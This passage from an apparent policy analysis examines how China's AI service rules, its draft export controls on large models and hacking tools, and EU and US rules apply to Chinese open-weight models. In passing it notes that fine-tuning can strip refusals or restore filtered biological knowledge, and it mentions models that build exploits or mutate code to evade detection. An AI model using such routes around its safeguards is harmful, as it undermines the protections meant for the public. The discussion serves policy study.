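The list of 31 risks doesn't mention hacking, weapons or loss of control. A strict official could perhaps classify some dangerous answers as terrorism, a threat to national security or "other content prohibited by laws". But the question banks test only what a model says, so a chatbot could pass all of them and still be able to turn the false-length flaw in the image library into a working exploit. The standard does require providers to check for backdoors and guard against malicious inputs, but those checks mainly protect the service from attackers and don't measure how much the model could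 help them.

### Three companies and their duties

Suppose one company trains a model and only posts the weights, a second trains its own model and runs a chatbot on it, and a third builds a chatbot on someone else's model. Both chatbots are general-purpose and open to the public in mainland China.

| | Only posts weights | Chatbot on its own weights | Chatbot on another company's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
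| Provider under the Measures? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment and filing | Probably none | Security assessment and both filings | Local registration if it directly calls a filed model, otherwise probably a full filing |
| What users can see | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Model name and filing number | Name of the model it uses, with a filing or registration number |

The first column is an inference, because the Measures don't mention open-weight models. Weights generate nothing until somebody runs them, so a company that only posts weights is not obviously using AI "to provide services to the public". The CAC could interpret that phrase more broadly, and there seems to be no published ruling on the question. It has hardly mattered in practice because all six of the big developers also run services.

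ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. This registration appears to fall under export control, not the Measures.

The third company's obligations depend largely on how it uses the model. An app that directly calls a filed model, through an API or in some other way, only has to register with the local CAC office. By the end of October, 955 apps and functions had done so. A company that downloads weights and fine-tunes them has made a new model and apparently files it as one. Of 201 registered models in Beijing, 109 were fine-tuned versions of already registered models, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*. It is less clear whether registration is enough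 for a company that runs an unaltered copy on its own servers, because "some other way" might or might not include this.

If the first company never filed its model, the third has no filed model to call and probably has to make a full filing itself, though it knows much less about the model than the first company does. Under the standard, a filing is expected to include samples and source records for all the training data, which publishers of open weights normally don't release.

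A model that runs on the user's own device can still be subject to China's rules for AI services. In September the CAC announced filings for AI services from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun that run on phones (etnet, *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機*, 2026). The standard requires such services to check their output on the device, keep safety logs and receive updates whenever the phone is online. The companies can meet these requirements because, unlike publishers of open weights, they still control the software around the model.

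### What stays private

The Cyberspace Administration of China announces the names and number of services that have completed their filings. Its November notice doesn't include test results, the number of applicants that failed or the reasons they failed. The standard also requires a service to describe its limitations to users and summarise for them the models and algorithms it uses.

The authorities don't publish the assessment reports, the pass rates or what companies have told officials about their training data. The question banks and keyword lists also stay private, because publishing them would help people get around the tests. Article 19 requires everyone involved in an assessment or inspection to protect commercial secrets, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own results. DeepSeek or Z.ai could therefore release a safety assessment.

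A user can therefore learn from a filing number that the service went through the procedure, but not whether the model scored 90% or 99%, or whether anyone tested it for hacking.

### What came after 2023

The binding Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in effect since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard supplies the technical details. At the end of 2025, a notice on filings in Beijing reminded services already on the market of the labelling duty, according to Zhitong Finance (2025). The labels help people recognise synthetic content but do not protect against an exploit, and anyone who runs a model privately can leave them out.

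China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. As a national law, it ranks above the 2023 Measures. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article gives the authorities a basis for further rules, but it doesn't require developers to test a model for any particular danger. The amendments also raised fines for serious violations, which matters to chatbot operators because Article 21 of the Measures takes its penalties partly from this law.

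The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers far more of these dangers but is not binding. The standards committee TC260 and the emergency team CNCERT/CC, both under the CAC, released it in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

The Framework identifies two risks from open models. Defects in a base model can spread to everything that others build on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". The only remedy it proposes is to assess more carefully how defects spread, which addresses only the first risk. Sheehan and Singer find this remedy unsatisfying.

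The section on weapons is more concrete. The drafters acknowledge that broad training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and warn, as quoted in China Daily, that extremists could use a model to "acquire relevant know-how". They recommend excluding sensitive data on these weapons and on missiles from training. This is sensible advice for an open-weight model, because *Deep Ignorance* found that the effects of such filtering can survive a good deal of retraining.

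To guard against loss of control, the Framework recommends that humans make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A company can build these controls into its own service but not into downloaded copies, so the advice is hard to reconcile with China's support for open release.

### The law still to come

China has no comprehensive AI law. The justice minister said in March 2026 that the government would speed up research on AI legislation, and officials have repeated the promise several times since. In July the state planning agency said it would speed up work on an "AI Law", according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

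The fullest account came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, more specific rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. According to 凤凰网, Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He offered companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes for supervised trials, and said the state would keep encouraging open development.

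The phrase "life cycle" could prove important because the 2023 Measures mostly apply once a service reaches the public, whereas a life-cycle standard could cover training, internal use and the decision to publish weights. It is unknown whether it will, because Wang announced intentions, not a text. It is also unclear whether companies would have to disclose incidents to the public or only to a regulator. A month later, the AI policy expert Gong Ke was still urging China to make incident reporting mandatory, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

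### Political content and dangerous capability

The published rules support critics who say that China regulates political content heavily and dangerous capability lightly. Whether a service needs an assessment depends on its power to sway the public, so a mediocre chatbot needs one, while a model that builds exploits doesn't as long as the mainland public can't use it as a service. A provider must write at least 400 test questions about socialist core values but isn't required to write any about exploits. Sheehan and Singer, who take Chinese safety policy seriously, also regard control of political content as the main force behind the binding rules, and didn't expect that to change.

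Others think standards and informal direction already steer developers on capability. Chinese guidance can quickly become standards. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after the first version of the Framework, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Companies that sit on the drafting committees can see new requirements coming and adapt early. Ministries can also put pressure on a company even when it has not clearly broken the law. Alibaba Cloud, for example, lost its partnership over the Log4j flaw.

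The best evidence for this view comes from autumn 2026. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Between 24 October and 16 November, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each launched a model whose training they had changed to limit attack skills, although no published rule required the change.

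That is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. The companies may have been reacting to foreign criticism, to one another or to the draft export rules of 16 October. The draft can't easily explain Moonshot's decision, since the company announced its filtered model only eight days later and must have trained it earlier. Officials may have spoken to the companies in private, though no public document shows this. If they did, they can't have asked for much, because Moonshot's filtered model was still better at building exploits than GLM-5.3.

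The evidence that guidance turns into rules is also weaker than it looks, because the standards Sheehan and Singer could cite as already in force covered labelling, which again concerns content. The critics' view accurately describes the law in December 2026. The other view may well be right about where the law is heading, and the standard for grading risks could show whether it is. The Framework's grading system takes account of an AI system's "level of intelligence" as well as how, and how widely, people use it. If the standard defines that level through tests of hacking or biology, and the CAC asks for the results when a company files, Chinese developers will for the first time have to answer to a regulator for what their models can do.

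## Publishing weights as a technology export

A company that only posts weights has almost no duties under the 2023 Measures. But people abroad can download the weights, so posting them also exports technology from China, and the government controls some technology exports. Until October 2026, its list of controlled technologies did not include large AI models as such. Announcement 48 would add the largest and most capable of them, along with some hacking tools.

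### Prohibited and restricted technology

The Chinese government first published the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. CSET, which translated the July 2025 edition, notes that the restricted list is much longer and that the catalogue doesn't cover how officials review applications.

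Other regulations require an exporter of restricted technology to obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before it begins substantive negotiations or signs anything, and then to obtain the licence itself (National Law Review, 2026). Companies can freely export technology that is on neither list, but they must register the contract.

The 2023 edition of the catalogue lists broad grounds for a ban, including national security, the public interest, public morals and human health.

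China has a separate Export Control Law for "dual-use" items, which in that law means items with both civilian and military uses. In April 2026, the law firm Han Kun described this system and the catalogue system as parallel and only partly overlapping. Announcement 48 belongs to the catalogue system.

### From TikTok to the July talks

In 2020, Donald Trump's administration told TikTok to sell its American business to a US buyer or face a ban. Beijing then added algorithms to its export-control catalogue, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation technology.

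Officials had no such listing to rely on in the case of Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Beijing forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. In ChinaTalk's interpretation, part of Announcement 48 would require an export licence for any similar sale, even if the company had moved abroad.

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent about a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, Z.ai and TikTok's owner ByteDance took part, along with officials from the state planning agency. According to World Journal's account of the Reuters report (2026), the talks covered closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones, and the limits might apply only to future models. Participants also discussed making leaks of core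 AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI startups. Quartz noted that the talks had no timeline and might lead to nothing.

Reuters' sources said that Chinese officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos and how the United States might use the model's ability to find flaws. The consultancy Trivium China noted in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) that Washington was already working with American developers to control the release of such tools, and thought Beijing wanted a similar role. Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source, so the ministry had to write limits that left room for open release.

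Companies apparently influenced the text. Two lawyers at the Dacheng firm, quoted in UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, compared the published draft with one from a few months earlier. They found that officials had changed the conditions in several AI entries and adopted some of the companies' suggestions.

### What the draft would control

The ministries published the draft on 16 October. It adds 40 entries, 23 on AI and the rest on biomedicine and solar power. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

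Two entries deal with hacking. The first would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to escape detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The second would require a licence to export AI-assisted tools for finding security flaws, if they meet set benchmarks. The 2021 vulnerability rules already limit what a Chinese team may tell foreigners about a flaw, and the second entry would also restrict exports of the tools used to find flaws.

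A tool that spots the false length in the image library would therefore be restricted at most, while one that builds the malicious picture and redesigns it whenever antivirus software recognises it might be prohibited. This distinction works for specialised products such as 360's Tulongfeng but is much harder to apply to a general programming model like GLM-5.3, which can both find the flaw and build exploits. If officials classed such a model as malicious-code technology, its developer could not publish the weights at all. If they decided that neither entry covers general models, the most widely available hacking tools would fall outside both.

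Two more entries depend on training data. Chinese law ranks sensitive data, with "core data" at the top and "important data" below it. China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked, according to The Straits Times. The draft would prohibit the export of models that were trained on core data and offer a service, and would restrict the export of those trained on important data. The restriction would apply even if the data never leaves China, because the weights may contain what the model learned from it.

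The important-data entry would not cover a model if the data was lawfully public, or if important data made up no more than 0.1% of what the developer used and the developer met further conditions. For example, the model must not reproduce the data in its answers, and the data must not have substantially improved research capability in the field concerned. In a training collection of 30 trillion word fragments, 0.1% is 30 billion, which is a great deal of sensitive text. The bigger weakness is that officials can't determine the share from the weights. They would have to rely on the developer's records, and a developer that collected text from across the web may not know the share either.

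The remaining AI entries include certain agents, chip designs, ways of linking more than 10,000 AI chips, voice recognition, and translation between Chinese and minority languages.

### Three tests for a large model

The entry most relevant to open weights covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training or use. A company would need a licence to export any of it if the model meets one of three criteria.

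A test based on **training compute** would cover models trained with at least 10^26 operations (calculations) in total, a figure American rules have also used. A common estimate multiplies active parameters by the number of word fragments in training, then by six. By that estimate, MiniMax's M4, with 66 billion active parameters, would have needed about 250 trillion word fragments to reach the threshold. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have crossed it, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much compute, according to estimates by Epoch AI. The test would therefore cover no Chinese models for now, and it suits them poorly because their mixture-of-experts designs need fewer calculations.

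Anyone can check whether a model has **at least 2 trillion parameters** once its weights are public. Among the current models of the six main Chinese developers, Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4 meet this threshold, while GLM-5.4, Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash are far below it. But a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion. Size is also a poor guide to danger, as V4.1-Flash beat the far larger K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test. A fixed number also becomes outdated quickly, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technology from the list.

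**One test is whether a model ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.** The draft refers to rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign testers and by large industrial platforms. These can cover criteria such as overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. Unlike the other two tests, this one can adapt as models improve, but it is the hardest to apply. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A cheap, mediocre model could fall under export controls because many people use it, and so could a model that ranks among the ten safest in the world. A model could also enter the top ten after its developer has planned a release but before the release takes place.

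These tests are alternatives, and they are separate from the data entries. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times treats important data and 2 trillion parameters as a single combined condition, but National Law Review, Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) all list them separately. Under the Bloomberg version, a huge model trained only on ordinary text would need no licence.

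### What already binds

The bans and licences are proposals, but a duty to register is not. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology in the draft, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the text of the announcement, lists four situations:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
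- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or actual controller changes to a foreign one.
- The ministry expressly requires registration in some other case.

The duty also covers exports that began before 16 October but were unfinished. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then report who is sending what to whom, where, for what purpose and at what price. According to National Law Review, this is a filing rather than an approval, so companies do not have to wait for officials to agree.

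The announcement doesn't list open release among its four situations. But an MIT licence gives anyone in the world permission to use the model, so publishing weights under one looks like licensing technology for use abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

Later events support that interpretation. On 22 October, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed the open release and overseas licensing of models. MiniMax confirmed to Reuters the next day that it had registered "some recently released and upcoming models", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. If Yuyuantantian is right, the whole procedure took at most six days.

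The headline of The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) wrongly describes the registration as an approval. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the state-media post didn't say which models the companies had registered or where they would be exported. The obvious candidates are the models the two companies updated or opened in October, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Both have far fewer than 2 trillion parameters, so if these were the models, they either ranked in some top ten or fell under another entry, or the companies registered to be safe. A company unsure whether it must register has good reason to do so, since filing takes days and a mistake could mean trouble with the ministry. MiniMax's "upcoming" models may include M4, which is clearly above the size limit.

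Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after the post. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it also met the size test and Moonshot should have registered it. Moonshot does not seem to have said whether it did.

The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. They had set no date for the final version. For the previous full revision, the commerce ministry's notice (2022) asked for comments by 28 January 2023, and the ministries issued the final catalogue almost 11 months later, on 21 December. At the same pace, they would issue the new one in October 2027. They could well be quicker this time, because they are adding 40 entries, while in 2022 they proposed deleting 32, changing 36 and adding seven.

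The draft has not stopped open releases. Tencent, for example, published Hy4's weights five days after the comment period ended.

### One model, four ways to deliver it

Suppose a Chinese company has trained but not yet published a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and used no core or important data to train it. The model meets the size test. The rules that would apply to it under the draft depend on how the company provides it to foreign users. The last column of the table follows the commerce ministry's published answers, which ITHome (2026) reproduces in full. The column on registration is partly inferred from the four situations.

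| Delivery | What leaves China | Registration now? | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| API run from servers in China | Only the model's answers | Probably not | No export licence for the model |
| The company's own servers abroad | The weights, but the company keeps control of them | Unclear, but likely if a foreign subsidiary receives a licence to use them | An export, with an automatic licence possible if the risks are "relatively controllable" |
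| Installation for a foreign client | The weights, which the client then holds | Yes | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Open publication | The weights, for anyone to copy | Apparently yes | Automatic licensing or similar help, and no control once the model is public |

Transferring the technology counts as an export, but providing access to a service does not. A company that has moved the weights to a foreign data centre to run its product therefore can't avoid a licence by calling the product an API. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, but doesn't define how small they must be.

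The strictest procedure applies to giving one known client under contract a private copy of the weights, which is odd because publishing them makes them available to everyone. Suppose a German bank wants a private copy and the ministry refuses the licence. The company could still serve the bank from China through the API, but the bank may not want to send its data there. The company could also publish the weights for everyone, and the bank could download them. National Law Review advises foreign customers that a hosted service may be easier to obtain than the weights. Customers of models that are already open don't face this problem.

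### Could the ministry refuse a release?

Technology that has "entered the public domain" through open source or academic papers is exempt, and the ministry also promises automatic licences for the act of open-sourcing. The two apply at different stages. An unreleased model's weights are not public, so the developer can't rely on the exemption when it first publishes them and has to use the automatic licence. Once the weights are public, the exemption applies, and other people can share copies without permission.

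A developer that skipped the licence would presumably have broken the rules on the day of release, even though its later exports of the same file would be exempt. The exemption also does not cover a new version until its weights are public. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, for example, but the weights of K3.1 Pro were new and therefore not yet public. ChinaTalk sees this as an incentive to publish large models before the final rules take effect.

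An automatic licence sounds like one that officials can't refuse. The ministry said the procedure would "basically" let companies export as soon as they report, which Global Times translates as exports proceeding "upon registration". DeepSeek's and MiniMax's quick registrations are consistent with this. If officials applied the ministry's statement literally, companies would have to do little more than notify them before exporting.

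There are reasons to doubt that the ministry's procedure would simply help developers get licences. The ministry has not published the procedure or said who qualifies. The help covers only restricted technology, so a developer would get no licence if officials decided that its model contained core data or prohibited malicious-code technology. An ordinary application for a technology licence concerns a deal with a particular recipient, but an open release has no known recipient or final use, so officials will have to decide what the developer must tell them instead. Even without a formal power to refuse, the ministry would learn of a release beforehand and could ask the company to wait. Alibaba Cloud's experience over Log4j suggests that few companies would ignore such a request.

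Refusals will therefore probably be rare but possible. The ministry could refuse a licence only before a release, because nobody can recall published weights. An automatic licence issued on the day of the request would leave no time to assess the model, and CAISI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. If Chinese officials want to stop a dangerous release, they will have to test the model before the developer files, or give up the promise of an immediate licence.

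### Secrets, danger or bargaining power

The draft makes most sense as protection for trade secrets. It covers source code and training methods as well as weights, but not APIs, because their users never receive the technology. Its entries on chip design and large computing clusters cover knowledge that competitors would want but that has little to do with criminal misuse. The July talks on leaks and foreign investment also support this reading, as does a Financial Times headline from 21 July, listed by the Hoover Institution (2026), about stopping the West from acquiring Chinese technology and startups. Easy licences for open release can still fit this reading, even though publishing weights gives away much of a model's value, because the developer chooses to publish and usually keeps its training data and code private.

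The commerce ministry says its main reason is to control dangerous capabilities. It warned that malicious-code technology could reach "non-state actors or malicious entities", threaten critical systems and endanger the shared security of humanity. The two hacking entries fit this reason well, and they appeared just as developers were reducing their models' hacking abilities. The tests for large models fit it badly. None measures the ability to build an exploit, unless a hacking ranking counts towards the top ten, and none concerns biological weapons. The draft also leaves API access unrestricted, however dangerous the model, and makes open publication easier than a sale to a known client. A rule written mainly to prevent misuse would restrict API access to dangerous models and make open publication harder than such a sale.

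Others see the catalogue as a bargaining tool. ChinaTalk describes it as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that other countries depend on and Beijing can threaten to withhold. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance", because it covers industries in which China has a growing edge. World Journal (2026) presented the draft as an answer to American limits on chips. The ministry denies targeting any country, but it promises easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it clearly expects foreign governments to value access to Chinese technology.

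Beijing trades export controls for concessions. Global Times' *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 US entities* reports that in November, after trade talks with Washington, Beijing agreed to keep suspending controls on 16 American entities for another two months. Those controls belong to the separate dual-use system, though. Models also give Beijing less leverage than rare earths, because a factory needs new magnets every month, while a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it indefinitely. Beijing could withhold only the next model, and American developers sell alternatives.

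ChinaTalk warns against separating these motives too sharply, and quotes Xi Jinping's 2020 remark that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". An official who holds that view would see protecting a training method as part of protecting the country.

The wording of the large-model entry still supports the first reading, while the hacking entries reflect a real concern about misuse. Bargaining power may be a welcome by-product of both, because the ministry can control how quickly it issues licences. The first refusals would reveal more about its priorities. If officials stop a private sale of training code but let the same company publish its weights, they are protecting secrets. If they hold back a model because it builds exploits too well, they are more concerned about misuse than the draft's thresholds suggest. If the ministry delays licences for customers in one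 country during a trade dispute, it is using them to bargain, even if it says the controls are not aimed at anyone.

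## How US and EU rules reach a Chinese open-weight model

China's export rules apply when model weights leave the country, and foreign rules may apply when they arrive elsewhere. A rule has legal reach if it applies to the company or the model, and practical reach if an authority can make somebody obey it. Rules for open weights often have one without the other. The EU's AI Act applies to a Hangzhou startup whose only presence in Europe is a file on Hugging Face, but the officials who enforce the Act may have nobody there to fine. The United States has few rules that apply to Chinese weights, but it could enforce such rules against Hugging Face and many of the other hosts that distribute the weights, because they are American.

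### When a download enters the EU market

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The flagship models of the six main Chinese developers far exceed that compute threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

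A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available there, whether through an API, an app or a download. The company can be based anywhere. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so Moonshot, not Hugging Face, is the provider of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

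A developer can avoid being the model's provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences contain no such exclusion, because they give everyone the same permission. If a developer excludes the EU but a European firm still builds the model into a product there, that firm becomes the provider under the guidelines.

### What the open-source exemption removes

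Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities to request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training data.

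A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before it places the model on the market.

The open-source exemption removes the first two duties and the need for a representative. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. The developer can still sell optional services, such as a paid API, as long as the weights are free.

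Some of the Chinese licences would fail this test. The table shows how the guidelines apply to the current models, leaving aside systemic risk for now.

| Model | Terms | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | MIT | Probably |
| Tencent Hy4 | Apache 2.0 | Probably |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review for providers with over $10 billion in revenue | Doubtful |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Separate agreement for companies that sell access and take in over $20 million a year | Probably not |
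| GLM-5.4, MiniMax M4, Qwen4-Max | Weights not public | No |

Moonshot's licence fails because the Commission counts a charge or a separate licence above a certain scale as making money from the model. Z.ai's is harder to judge. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms based on objective criteria, but not restrictions that begin once a product has a certain number of users, and a revenue limit works much like a user limit.

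A staged release also delays the exemption. If Europeans could use Kimi K3 during the eleven days before Moonshot released the weights, the company had to provide the full documentation and have a representative from the first day.

### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

The exemption exists because open models help research and business, and because a developer that publishes its weights and architecture has already been fairly transparent. Neither reason makes a powerful model less dangerous, so the AI Act withdraws the exemption from models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

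According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must test it, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. For an open-weight model, the duty to prevent theft makes sense only until the developer releases the weights.

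The Commission's method of counting operations makes it harder to stay below the limit. It treats everything a provider does after the first large training run as work on the same model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so under this reading their operations are added together. The same goes for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The provider must also count the computing it used to generate private synthetic training data, including data it discarded. But it doesn't have to count the training of a larger model whose answers it used to teach a smaller one, so a small model can gain a lot of ability without a high total.

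The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25. This can happen before training starts, because companies plan their computing in advance. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe. Moonshot's data filtering, for example, might count as reducing the risk but would not take K3.1 Pro out of the category.

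Many people consider the figure too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described it as outdated because it reflects 2023 technology, and expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but by April the Commission had not committed to one. A much higher figure would exempt most Chinese models from the presumption, and the Commission would then have to designate the dangerous ones individually.

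### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 93*, it may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

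Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the same access to a model that the provider's own employees have, including to the weights, when it evaluates the model. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the AI Act.

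The Commission doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. Its Joint Research Centre already runs Chinese models on its own secure computers without having negotiated special access with their developers, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing Politico. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also trying out several. The right to employee-level access still matters for what the developer has not published. For example, the Commission could arguably ask to test Moonshot's unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro, because the Commission counts all versions from one training run as the same model.

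A recall does little once people have downloaded the weights. The power to stop a release is more promising in theory. Z.ai and MiniMax are preparing to publish the weights of models they already offer as a service. If Europeans can use those services, the models are on the EU market, and the Commission could act before the weights come out. It would need evidence of an infringement and a serious risk within a few weeks, and the company would have to obey.

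The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests about safety went to roughly ten companies with the most advanced models, and requests about copyright went to roughly 20 companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* attributes these figures to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission had earlier declined to name the companies or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

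The safety letters included a question about how companies monitor the use of their models after release. An open-weight developer can monitor use only on its own servers.

### Who has signed, and who may have complied anyway

The simplest way to show compliance is to sign the code of practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. None of the six main Chinese developers was on the list in September 2026, and neither was Meta.

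Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't can expect more questions and tests. They must also show in some other way that they comply with the law, preferably by comparing their own measures with the code's. A Chinese developer without a public safety framework would probably fare badly in that comparison.

The list doesn't show whether a company has appointed a representative or notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Z.ai or Alibaba could have done both without signing. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, expects providers to have appointed a representative by now, according to Mätzler, whose firm acts as one for AI companies.

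A representative would make a distant developer easier to reach, because the authorities can address the representative instead of the provider, according to Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The resignation would be a useful warning, but it would also leave the Commission without its contact in Europe.

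### When a European firm becomes the provider

A German bank that runs GLM-5.3 unchanged on its own servers does not take over Z.ai's duties, and adapting the model to the bank's own documents normally does not change that. According to the guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

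If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A firm would have to train MiniMax's M4 on more than 8 trillion word fragments to reach that limit, using the common estimate of six operations per active parameter for each word fragment. For a model without systemic risk, the limit is a hundred times lower, or about 84 billion word fragments for a model of the same size. A European firm therefore needs to know which kind of model it has, but it has to guess if the developer never notified the Commission.

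The rule spares ordinary businesses, as intended, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger. *Deep Ignorance* used up to 300 million word fragments to try to restore a model's biological knowledge. Doing the same to a model like M4 would take about 1/28,000 of the computing limit, and removing a model's refusals can take less. The actual legal test is whether the change greatly affects the model's systemic risk. A person who uploads an "uncensored" Chinese model has arguably met that test, even though the rule of thumb suggests otherwise.

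A firm that does become the provider has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and the firm must notify the Commission and manage the risks.

### What American rules cover

The United States has no federal equivalent of these duties. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argued in October that, for American companies, the result is close to a licensing system, because the government has other ways to pressure them. A Chinese developer risks less by declining. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without the framework, but only after the weights were released.

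The US government can put considerable pressure on a domestic company. That month, Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos worldwide because the government's order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards.

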